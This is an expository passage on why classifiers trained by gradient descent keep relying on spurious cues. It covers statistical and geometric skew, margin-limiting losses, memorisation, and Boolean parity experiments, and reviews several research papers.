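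The remaining reliance still matters for the bird half hidden by reeds. If its core signal is a tenth of the usual strength and the background is wrong, its margin is $\gamma_c/10 - \gamma_s$, which becomes positive only at around $t = 10^5$. With a twentieth of the usual signal, the margin doesn't become positive until about $t = 6 \times 10^9$.

### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew, because it comes from the number of examples in each group and not from where the examples lie. Their Theorem 2 extends it to core features with many dimensions. In the notation used here, it says that

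$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_s(t)}{\gamma_c(t)} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "at least" and "at most" up to constant factors. The result holds for large $t$ under these conditions:

- The classifier is linear, starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the exponential loss.
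- The core feature predicts the label perfectly, and its distribution is the same in training and at test.
- The cue takes two values, $+B$ and $-B$, and is independent of the core feature once the label is known.
- The input contains the core feature and the cue as separate coordinates.
- The core feature has the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples, so the max-margin solution doesn't use the cue.
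- The agreement rate satisfies $0.5 \le p < 1$.

The full version of the theorem replaces the two 1s in the lower bound with $c = 2(2M-1)/B^2$ and divides the bound by $M$. Here $M$ is the largest training margin of the max-margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest training margin is 1.

Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$, where there is no correlation to learn. The lower bound is more informative because it rules out a quick end to reliance on the cue. The constants in the proof make the bounds loose. For the two-feature model at $p = 0.9$ and $t = 10^6$, they put relative reliance between 0.8% and 16%, and the exact value is 8%.

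Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect by training linear classifiers with small random batches. On 2,048 examples from the two-feature model, the cue's share of the weight norm seemed to stall at a level that rose with $p$, although in theory it should go to zero. They then used a dataset for estimating obesity from people's habits and measurements, with a preference for public transport as the spurious cue. They built two training sets with equal numbers of distinct people in the majority and minority groups, then repeated the majority examples until $p$ was 0.75 in one set and 0.85 in the other. Over up to 10,000 epochs, the cue's share of the weights approached its final value near zero very slowly, and more slowly when $p$ was 0.85.

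### Where the logarithm comes from

The $1/\ln t$ rate is a general property of gradient descent on separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, the weights of a linear classifier behave as

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution and $\rho(t)$ is a residual that stays bounded for almost every dataset. This holds for any starting point and any small enough step size.

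The logarithm arises because an example with margin $m$ contributes a gradient proportional to $e^{-m}$. A margin that grows at the rate $e^{-m}$ reaches about $\ln t$ by time $t$, when the loss is about $1/t$. The direction of the weights, $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$, approaches its limit much more slowly, with an error that shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, so it can still be far from that limit when the loss is already tiny.

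In the two-feature model, the max-margin solution has a core weight of 1 and a cue weight of 0. The cue's weight therefore comes entirely from the residual, which at $p = 0.9$ tends to $-0.51$ for the core feature and $1.10$ for the cue. The agreement rate affects only this residual, so it doesn't change the direction the weights converge to, but it has a lasting effect on how far they lag behind.

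The approach is so slow because the gradients vanish. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that for linear models with exponential loss, enlarging the steps to offset the shrinking gradient improves the rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. Ignoring constants, this is a drop from 0.07 to 0.01 at $t = 10^6$, and from 0.04 to 0.00003 at $t = 10^{12}$. They also found that, with fixed steps, no heavier-tailed loss in the family they studied converges faster than the exponential loss.

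It is less certain how much of this carries over to real networks. Soudry and colleagues point out that their result applies directly to the last layer if the representation stops changing and separates the classes. Nacson and colleagues show that deep linear networks also converge to the max-margin solution, under extra assumptions. Neither result covers a network whose representation is still changing.

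The optimiser matters too. In a simple example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the solution that gradient descent approaches, even after two million epochs. In the two-feature model at a given $p$, the training loss alone determines relative reliance late in training. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a Boolean task at the lowest training loss that both had reached. The network trained with Adam had higher test accuracy, and the cue was less decodable from it. Decodability doesn't directly measure reliance, but the accuracy gap suggests that networks trained to the same loss with different optimisers can differ in how much they rely on the cue.

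### Duplicating the majority examples

In most datasets with a spurious cue, the majority group has more distinct examples as well as more examples in total. This makes statistical skew hard to isolate, because extra variety in one group can push the max-margin solution itself towards the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this problem by copying images, which changes the group sizes without adding new points to separate.

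The MNIST task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the cue was an extra image channel that was all on or all off. The control set contained 30,000 digits twice, once with the cue agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. The skewed set added nine more copies of the agreeing images, giving 330,000 images and a 10:1 ratio of agreeing to disagreeing images, or $p \approx 0.91$. A fully connected network was trained on each set for 50 epochs.

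For CIFAR-10, the cue was a set of coloured lines with ten possible patterns, one for each class. The control set combined 5,000 photographs with every pattern, so the cue carried no information about the class. The skewed set added 81 more copies of each matching combination, bringing the total to 455,000 images. Nagarajan and colleagues also give this ratio as 10:1, but the set sizes imply about 9:1, or $p \approx 0.90$. The network was a small ResNet, trained for 200 epochs.

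At test time, they varied the strength of the cue and also made it always or never agree with the label. In both tasks, the networks trained on the skewed sets were more vulnerable to these changes. One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the CIFAR-10 comparison, evidently by mistake. The paper shows the results as curves, without exact figures.

The design is good because copying leaves the max-margin solution of a linear classifier unchanged. The effect appeared even though the skewed sets had 5.5 and 9 times as much training data, which meant longer training for the same number of epochs, and the two-feature model predicts that longer training reduces relative reliance. But the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not fully robust either, so statistical skew can't be the only cause of reliance in a real network.

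Copying an example nine times is much like multiplying its loss by ten, which researchers call importance weighting. The evidence on importance weighting seems to point the other way. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affects deep networks early in training, but that its effect diminishes as training continues if the network can separate the training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that, on linearly separable synthetic data, the weights made little difference to the decision boundary by epoch 10,000.

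The two-feature model is consistent with both findings. Weighting changes the residual but not the max-margin solution, so its effect on the boundary fades as $1/\ln t$ while its effect on the cue's absolute weight remains. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) likewise concludes that importance weighting affects the speed of convergence on linearly separable data. Whether the effect on the boundary appears to be gone after a few hundred epochs therefore depends on how sensitive the test is. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalizing large weights restores some of the effect, and such a penalty also changes the solution that the two-feature model converges to.

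### What "freezing" means

A network's reliance on the cue can still change after training error reaches zero. An example with a margin of 0.1 is classified correctly but still has a logistic loss of 0.64, so it continues to affect the weights almost as much as before.

In the two-feature model, the core weight's growth slows gradually, at a rate of about $1/t$, which is also the value of the loss. Each doubling of the training time adds 0.69 to the core margin, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

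Soudry and colleagues observed a similar slowdown in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

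Over the last 2,000 epochs, the norm grew by only 6% and training accuracy did not change. Validation loss would have been misleading, since it more than doubled over the run while validation error fell. Soudry and colleagues explain that growing weights increase the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes, and they recommend monitoring validation error instead. Validation error can reveal reliance on a spurious cue only if the validation set includes minority examples with a weak core signal.

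The cue's weight slows down much more than the core weight, because the majority and minority pulls on it nearly cancel. In the two-feature model at $p = 0.9$, it changes at about $2.2/t^2$. At $t = 1{,}000$ it is still growing, but roughly 450 times more slowly than the core weight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe later gradients as taking an exponentially long time to get rid of the absorbed cue. In their own exact solution, however, the cue weight never falls and only shrinks relative to the core weight.

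Freezing also makes late corrections slow. Suppose that after training for a long time $T$ at $p = 0.9$, the data are balanced so that $p = 0.5$. The loss now pushes the cue weight toward its best value, zero, but only slowly, because the margins are already large and the gradients small. Reducing the weight from 1.10 to 0.1 takes about $7T$ of further training. Balancing the groups from the start would keep the cue weight at zero in this model, which is why Nagarajan and colleagues suggest oversampling the minority group. Last-layer retraining avoids much of the problem by fitting the layer from scratch.

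### Losses with a target margin

The network keeps relying on the cue because a larger margin always lowers the logistic loss. As long as both groups' margins keep growing, the loss falls towards zero, even if one group's margin stays larger than the other's.

Squared loss works differently. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, it equals $(1 - \text{margin})^2$, so a margin of 3 costs as much as a margin of $-1$. Minimising the two-margin version over $\gamma_s$ gives

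$$\gamma_s = (2p-1)(1-\gamma_c).$$

At $p = 0.9$, the best cue margin is 0.8 when the core feature is unknown and 0 when $\gamma_c = 1$. Training approaches this optimum quickly because the gradient shrinks only in proportion to the remaining gap. Gradient flow on the two-feature model brings relative reliance on the cue below 1% by $t = 10$, compared with 46% under exponential loss. The cue's own contribution falls to zero, so the core feature replaces it.

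The result depends heavily on the core signal being equally strong in every image. Suppose it is 0.5 in half the images and 1.5 in the other half, with the same mix in both groups. A linear classifier can no longer give every image a margin of 1, so using the cue helps reduce the squared loss. At $p = 0.9$, the best fit has a core weight of 0.59 and a cue weight of 0.33. It misclassifies the minority images with the weak signal, and further training would not help. On the same data, logistic loss would eventually do better, because its max-margin solution ignores the cue. A flexible network might avoid this problem by learning to even out the core signal, but squared loss alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

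A loss that merely stops rewarding large margins isn't enough either. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, is zero for every margin of at least 1. A network with $\gamma_c = 3$ and $\gamma_s = 2$ has margins of 5 and 1, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing. Nacson and colleagues note that gradient descent on this loss typically ends at a solution that depends on the starting point. When started from zero, the two-feature model happens to end with no cue weight.

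The loss removes the cue reliably only if it rises again when the margin gets too large. If the loss has a single lowest point at some margin $m$, the two-margin loss is lowest when $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$ and $\gamma_c - \gamma_s$ both equal $m$, which forces $\gamma_s$ to be zero. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for a linear task with a perfect core feature, a two-valued cue and random noise. If there are more training examples than input dimensions, a classifier with the same positive margin on every training example must put all its weight on the core feature.

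They tested four such losses. One follows the logistic loss up to a threshold, then rises as the margin grows further, as if the margin were shrinking. Another multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, so that the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28 times a chosen temperature. The paper gives this margin as 0.278 times the temperature, but that figure is the output after it has been multiplied by the factor. The other two add a penalty on the size of the output to the ordinary loss.

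On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5% with the four new losses. On CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments and the cue is a mention of a demographic group, it rose from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. On CelebA it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, but each method had only two runs, and the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. When Puli and colleagues chose the training settings without using group labels, accuracy on CelebA rose more, from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7%.

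These improvements are consistent with the idea that unlimited margins help preserve reliance on the cue, but worst-group accuracy doesn't show whether the cue's absolute contribution fell. The improvements also don't show that slow convergence was the problem. Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to the max-margin solution itself, which relies more on the cue than on the core feature in their linear task. They argue that training for longer would therefore not help.

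## When the max-margin solution itself uses the cue

In the two-feature model, every bird has the same core signal, so the max-margin solution gives the background no weight, and relative reliance on the background stays above zero only because convergence is slow. In real images the core signal varies, since some birds are half hidden by reeds. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that with such variation the max-margin solution can itself give weight to the background. Relative reliance then settles at a positive level, however long training lasts.

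### Geometric skew

The max-margin solution points in the same direction as the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. We can therefore compare ways of fitting the data by their norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

In a simple example, a linear classifier has one weight for the core feature and one for the cue, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The weakest core signal in the minority groups is 1. The majority groups contain many more birds, including a few well-hidden ones with a core signal of only 0.1. Using the core feature alone, the classifier needs a weight of 10 to give the well-hidden birds a margin of 1. With a core weight of 1.82 and a cue weight of 0.82, their margin is $0.18 + 0.82 = 1$, and the margin of the hardest minority birds is $1.82 - 0.82 = 1$. The norm of the weights is then 1.99 instead of 10.

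| Weakest majority signal | Norm with core feature only | Max-margin core weight | Max-margin cue weight | Max-margin norm | Minority birds misclassified at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.37 | signal below 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 1.99 | signal below 0.45 |

All three classifiers fit the training data perfectly, but the last one would misclassify a new minority bird that is as well hidden as the hardest majority birds, because the bird's margin would be $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$.

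Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in difficulty between the groups geometric skew. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the smallest norm that fits all the training data using only the core feature, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the smallest norm that fits just the minority examples. These are 10 and 1 in the last row. The argument that the cue must carry weight has three steps:

1. Let the cue contribute a margin of 1. It then fits the majority by itself and leaves the minority at $-1$, so the core feature has to add 2 there. This takes a total norm of $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}$, or 2.24 in the example.
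2. The max-margin solution has the smallest norm of all, so its norm is at most 2.24.
3. If the cue contributes only $\gamma_s < 1$, the core feature must supply at least $1 - \gamma_s$ on every example, which takes a norm of at least $10(1 - \gamma_s)$. This stays within 2.24 only if $\gamma_s$ is at least 0.78.

The exact value is 0.82. There is also an upper limit, because a larger cue contribution makes the minority harder to fit. The core feature must supply $1 + \gamma_s$ there, and the total norm can't exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. The simplified form of their Theorem 1 puts the two limits together:

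$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; \gamma_s \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

In the example, this gives a range from 0.37 to 9, much looser than the steps above. Nagarajan and colleagues intended the bounds to show the direction of the effect. As the minority shrinks, the ratio of the norms falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises towards 1. Flipping the cue then changes a margin of 1 to about $-1$. When the two norms are equal, the upper bound is 0 and the classifier does not use the cue. The theorem assumes a perfect core feature and a two-valued cue, as in the previous section. The lower bound also requires the norm for the minority to be less than about half the norm for the majority.

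### Results on digits and photographs

The argument depends on the empirical claim that fitting more examples takes a larger norm. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on telling digits 0–4 from 5–9, after converting each image into 50,000 random features so that a linear classifier could separate the classes. The max-margin norm grew with the number of images, both on this task and on two classes of CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder images, but they leave the growth unexplained.

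They then added a cue of $\pm 100$, about a tenth of the norm of the digit features, and made it disagree with the label on every test image. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as $p$ rose from 0.5 to 1. Slow convergence can't explain this drop, because the classifier was already the solution that training converges to.

The evidence from neural networks is less direct. A ResNet lost at least about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line that matched the class in half the training images, though statistical skew may have contributed to the loss. Networks have no clear equivalent of the max-margin norm, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with training set size under SGD with a fixed learning rate. It levelled off under Adam with a decaying learning rate, and they attribute the levelling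 off to the decay.

Geometric skew can arise even when the cue is uncorrelated with the label. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green, independently of the label. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish, and a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20% when all the test images were greenish. They attribute this to the difference between the two colour channels, which is a copy of the photograph in bluish images and a negative of it in greenish ones. A classifier can use that difference to gain margin on nearly all the training data, but on greenish images it favours the wrong class. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

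### Fitting the exceptions through noise

The max-margin solution can use the cue even without hidden birds. In the linear task that Puli and colleagues studied, the core feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ in every example, so all examples are equally easy. The cue is $+10$ or $-10$, and the other 298 input dimensions are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples at $p = 0.9$ and tested it at $p = 0.1$.

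After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was about $10^{-9}$ and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the cue agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it disagreed.

The max-margin classifier fitted the minority training examples through their noise. In many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can raise one example's margin by adding weight along its noise vector while barely changing the other margins. This is memorisation, because a training example's noise doesn't recur in new data.

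An idealised calculation shows how much norm this saves. Keep the same core feature and cue, use 10,000 noise dimensions, and treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular. The max-margin solution then gives every training example a margin of 1, made up as follows:

| Majority and minority examples | Noise dimensions | Core feature | Cue | Noise, majority | Noise, minority | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
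| 900 and 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 900 and 100 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 0.20 |
| 500 and 500 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the cue contributes 17 times as much as the core feature. A new minority example has no memorised part, so its margin is around $0.04 - 0.70 = -0.66$. The first row explains an apparent conflict in the literature. An earlier analysis by Ahuja and colleagues found that linear classifiers learn only the core feature, but, as Puli and colleagues point out, it assumed no noise dimensions.

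Puli and colleagues proved a general version. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $k$ the number in the minority, $d$ the input dimension and $B$ the size of the cue. For large $n$, the max-margin solution almost certainly has $\gamma_s > \gamma_c$ if

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance. The result also covers cases where $d$ is smaller than $n$, so a model doesn't need more weights than training examples to fail in this way. But the theorem doesn't give the constants, and their own experiment would satisfy the second condition only if $C_1$ were below about 0.37.

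Puli and colleagues also criticise Nagarajan and colleagues' Theorem 1, because a positive cue weight doesn't have to cause errors. In their example, the classifier uses the cue and still gets every new minority example right. The theorem bounds the cue's own contribution, which is absolute reliance, while Puli and colleagues compare that contribution with the core feature's, which is relative reliance.

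With the paper's margin-control losses, which rise again when a margin gets too large, test accuracy on this task reached 100% within 5,000 epochs, while ordinary training was still below chance after 100,000. A two-layer network showed the same difference. On Waterbirds, the four losses also beat Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 71.7% and took about six times as long per epoch. On CivilComments, it matched the best of the four losses.

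But the theory behind these losses doesn't extend to the image networks. Equal margins rule out the cue only when there are more examples than dimensions. A larger model can reach the same margin on every example by combining the cue with memorisation, as in the second row of the table. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are no longer unique in such models, and they rely on experiments to show that the losses still help.

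### Memorised examples stop opposing the cue

In the two-margin loss, only the minority examples push the cue weight down, and memorisation weakens this push. Suppose it adds $\mu$ to the margin of each minority training example and nothing to the majority. When the margins are large, the best cue margin becomes

$$\gamma_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\mu}{2}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, a memorised part of $\mu = 4$ raises the cue's contribution from 1.10 to 3.10. This contribution is no longer bounded, because $\mu$ can keep growing as training continues. On new images $\mu$ is zero, so a minority bird is classified correctly only if its core margin is above 3.10, instead of 1.10.

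In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without noise specific to each example. They made the core feature fully predictive, set $p$ to 0.9, and scaled the cue up fivefold so that the classifier would learn it first. Without the noise, the classifier started with the cue, then shifted to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. With the noise, it memorised the minority training examples and kept relying on the cue.

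Bayat and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation is harmful in combination with memorisation. That holds in their example, but not for the hidden birds, where the classifier had only two features and nothing to memorise, and its max-margin solution still used the cue. Their theorem also requires only that the number of noise dimensions be much larger than $\log n$. This condition is too weak, because a linear classifier with far fewer weights than minority examples can't fit them all through noise.

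They address this by estimating how the model would classify each training example if it hadn't seen it. They train two networks on separate halves of the data, use each to predict the other half, and raise the loss on examples that these predictions get wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. However, the method also gives minority examples more influence in general, so these gains don't isolate memorisation as the cause.

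*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also predicts, using a simplified model, that the growth of majority margins always slows down, while the growth of a minority margin can accelerate if the cue's effect on it exceeds the core feature's.

Two studies looked for memorised minority examples inside trained networks. One of them, *FairDropout* (2025), found that changing a CelebA network's prediction took fewer dropped neurons for minority examples than for others. The researchers took this as a sign of memorisation, but a small margin would also make predictions easier to change.

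*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* provides a better test, because it compares training and test accuracy. The researchers selected the channels of a ResNet-50 with the largest weights or the largest loss gradients, and found them in many early layers as well as late ones. Zeroing the three with the largest weights changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 percentage points and test accuracy by only 0.3, as we would expect if the network had memorised those training images. However, this group has only 56 training images, so 10.7 points is six images. For landbirds on water, it changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2. The network had classified only 48% of the training landbirds on water correctly, so it hadn't memorised most of that group.

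The researchers then fine-tuned the network to produce similar representations with and without the top 0.01% of these channels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to as much as 57.8% on CelebA. But the fine-tuning also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared loss, which has a target margin. With cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 71.3%, so more than half of the gain on that dataset depended on the choice of loss.

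### Larger models

In early work, researchers attributed this problem to overparameterisation, making a model larger than it needs to be to fit the training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size with a loss that gave each group equal weight. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group accuracies below 40%, though their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, a small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models with zero training error reached at most 57.6%.

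They explained this by counting the examples that a model has to memorise. In their theory the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that uses it must memorise a fixed fraction of all the data, while one that uses a cleaner cue must memorise only the minority. The squared norm grows with $n$ in the first case and with the size of the minority in the second, so the max-margin solution favours the cue when the minority is small enough. Their proof requires $p$ to be at least 0.9995, but the effect was already clear in simulations at $p = 0.9$.

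Puli and colleagues' result changes this account by showing that the max-margin solution can use the cue even when the core feature isn't noisy. It also shows that the number of dimensions should be compared with the number of exceptions, not with the size of the whole dataset. A model that is small by the usual standard can therefore still memorise a few hundred minority images.

### What would make the max-margin solution drop the cue

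There is an exact condition for linear classifiers. The max-margin weights are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive only for support vectors, the examples with the smallest margin, and zero for the rest. If the cue is $+B$ or $-B$, its weight is

$$w_s = B\,(A_{\text{maj}} - A_{\text{min}}),$$

where $A_{\text{maj}}$ and $A_{\text{min}}$ are the sums of the coefficients in the majority and minority. The solution drops the cue only when these sums are equal. In the example with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, each minority coefficient would have to be nine times as large as each majority one, but it is only 6.3 times as large.

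The sums balance if the same core examples appear with both values of the cue, as in the control datasets that Nagarajan and colleagues built. Taking majority and minority birds from the same source isn't enough. The 240 minority images in Waterbirds are unlikely to include birds as hard as the hardest of the 4,555 majority images, and a large network can easily memorise 240 images. None of these papers measures how often ordinary datasets meet the condition. Since the norm grew with the number of images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, datasets with a small minority probably rarely meet it.

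Giving minority examples more weight in the loss doesn't help in the limit of long training, because it leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. Removing majority examples does change it. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, they kept 3.4% of the data, but a large network's worst-group accuracy reached 84.9%. This was about 10 points higher than that of the best model they trained on the full dataset with equal group weights.

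A classifier trained on balanced groups can still learn the core feature poorly. In the idealised example with 500 examples in each group, the cue contributes nothing, but memorisation supplies 0.91 of every training margin and the core feature only 0.09. The classifier would get about 62% of new examples right.

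## Experiments on Boolean tasks: separate neurons for cue and core

Qiu and colleagues trained networks on artificial data that had no examples with a weak core signal and gave the networks little chance to memorise exceptions. The networks eventually learned the core feature, but they also continued to encode the cue, mostly in separate neurons, unless the cue was only weakly correlated with the label.

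### Parity and staircase functions

Each example is a string of bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$. Some of the bits determine the core feature, others determine the cue, and the rest are irrelevant. In the parity tasks, a feature's value is the product of its bits, so it is $+1$ when an even number of them are $-1$. The core feature's value is the label. Here are two examples with three core bits and two cue bits:

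| Core bits | Cue bits | Irrelevant bits | Label | Cue | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1 | −1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1 | +1 | majority |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | +1 | −1 | minority |

Flipping any one of a feature's bits reverses its parity, and a network that has found all but one of the bits can predict the parity no better than if it had found none. The number of bits is the feature's degree, and the time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the degree.

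A threshold staircase function is easier to learn than parity. Its value is $+1$ if the sum $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$ is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise. For the core bits in the table, the sum is $-1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, so their staircase value is $-1$, although their parity is $+1$. In a 14-bit staircase, the first bit alone matches the label about 60% of the time, and a network can learn the short products first and build on them. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes staircases more representative of real data.

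The main parity task has a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10. In the main staircase task, the degrees are 7 and 14. To make the cue spuriously correlated with the core, each string is drawn with probability $p$ from those on which the two agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. At $p = 0.9$, this is the same as mixing 20% completely random strings with 80% on which they agree.

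This design gives precise control over how hard each feature is to learn. It also pairs every combination of core bits with both values of the cue. For a linear classifier, this pairing is enough to keep the cue out of the max-margin solution.

### Training and measurement

The network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of the input bits if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise (a ReLU). Qiu and colleagues trained both layers with SGD on batches of 64 strings, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay by default.

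They drew new strings for every batch, so the network had no fixed list of exceptions to memorise. It would also have been too small to memorise all possible strings. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, the length used to compare parity cues of different degrees, but the first layer has only about 2,000 weights for inputs of that length. An "epoch" in these experiments is 10,000 new strings.

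The two main measures are correlations on balanced test data. The core correlation is the average of the predicted class times the label, so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one at chance. A core correlation of 0.95 corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. The decoded correlation measures how well a logistic regression can recover the core feature or the cue from the hidden layer. Qiu and colleagues fitted this regression at the end of each epoch on up to 2,000 balanced examples and tested it on up to 2,000 others.

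### The order of learning

In the parity task at $p = 0.9$, the network first learned the cue and based its predictions entirely on it, and only later learned the core feature. The gradients at the start of training help explain this order. Qiu and colleagues calculated them for a neuron whose input weights all start at 1. For 21-bit strings, their formula gives a gradient for each cue bit about 16 times as large as for each core bit, measured relative to the irrelevant bits. At $p = 0.6$, it is still 4 times as large.

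The staircase networks learned both features at the same time, starting with the simplest products of each, so there isn't always a clear point in training when the core feature has been learned. This matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which stop a first network early and treat its mistakes as the minority group. On a harder staircase task and a harder image task, the overlap between the guessed and true minority groups stayed below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

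The cue also delayed learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, repeating the experiments 30 times. The count changed little until $p$ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. They suspect a threshold, but a smooth effect could look much the same. Once the network has learned the cue, the core feature keeps a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of its usual pull, and this fraction falls smoothly from 64% at $p = 0.8$ to 4% at $p = 0.99$. Even cues almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially.

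But even at $p = 0.99$, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. The results were worse when Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of strings. With 20,000 strings in the parity task, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. This may be partly because the network memorised the exceptions, though a smaller sample also makes a degree-10 parity harder to find.

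### What happened to the cue

At high $p$, the cue remained decodable long after the network had learned the core feature. The total weight in the cue neurons also stayed high in both the hidden and last layers. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 0.97 for cue neurons and 1.53 for core neurons. In the staircase task, the averages were 0.77 and 1.38.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the Boolean experiments with several strengths of weight decay, and the networks still retained the cue. A stronger penalty or a longer run might still remove it.

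At $p$ around 0.6, by contrast, the cue became less decodable and the total weight in the cue neurons fell as the network learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues describe this as forgetting without any change in the training data, unlike the better-known kind, in which a network loses an old skill while training on a new task.

The two-margin loss explains only part of this contrast. Learning the core feature halves the best cue margin at any agreement rate. Because a neuron's contribution is the product of its weights in the two layers, the margin halves if the weights in both layers fall by about 30%, so they could look fairly stable over a long run. But the proportional fall is the same at both agreement rates, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the cue became harder to decode only at the lower one. A poorly tuned probe is an unlikely explanation, because Qiu and colleagues found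 that changing the probe's settings usually made little difference.

### Whether the network still uses the cue

Decodability is more informative here than for image backgrounds. No single bit is correlated with the cue's parity, so a logistic regression fitted to the raw bits would predict it no better than chance. If a logistic regression fitted to the hidden layer recovers the parity, the hidden layer must have done most of the computation.

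The large last-layer weights suggest that the output also depends on the cue, but they don't prove it, because their effects could cancel out. The ratio of the averages, 0.97 to 1.53, also doesn't measure how much the network relies on the cue relative to the core feature, because it leaves out the number of neurons of each kind and how strongly they respond.

Qiu and colleagues also report the correlation between the network's predictions and the cue, but this can't show that the network has stopped relying on the cue. On balanced data, the cue is uncorrelated with the label, so if a network gets every label right, its predictions must also be uncorrelated with the cue, however much the cue contributes to its margins.

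Boolean tasks allow a much better test, because flipping one cue bit reverses the cue's parity and leaves the core bits unchanged. The average change in the margin is therefore exactly $2\gamma_s$. Plotting this change and $\gamma_c$ at each checkpoint would show whether the cue's contribution shrinks or the core feature's contribution just grows faster. Without that measurement, the experiments give strong evidence that the cue remains in the representation but weaker evidence about how much the network relies on it.

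### Separate neurons

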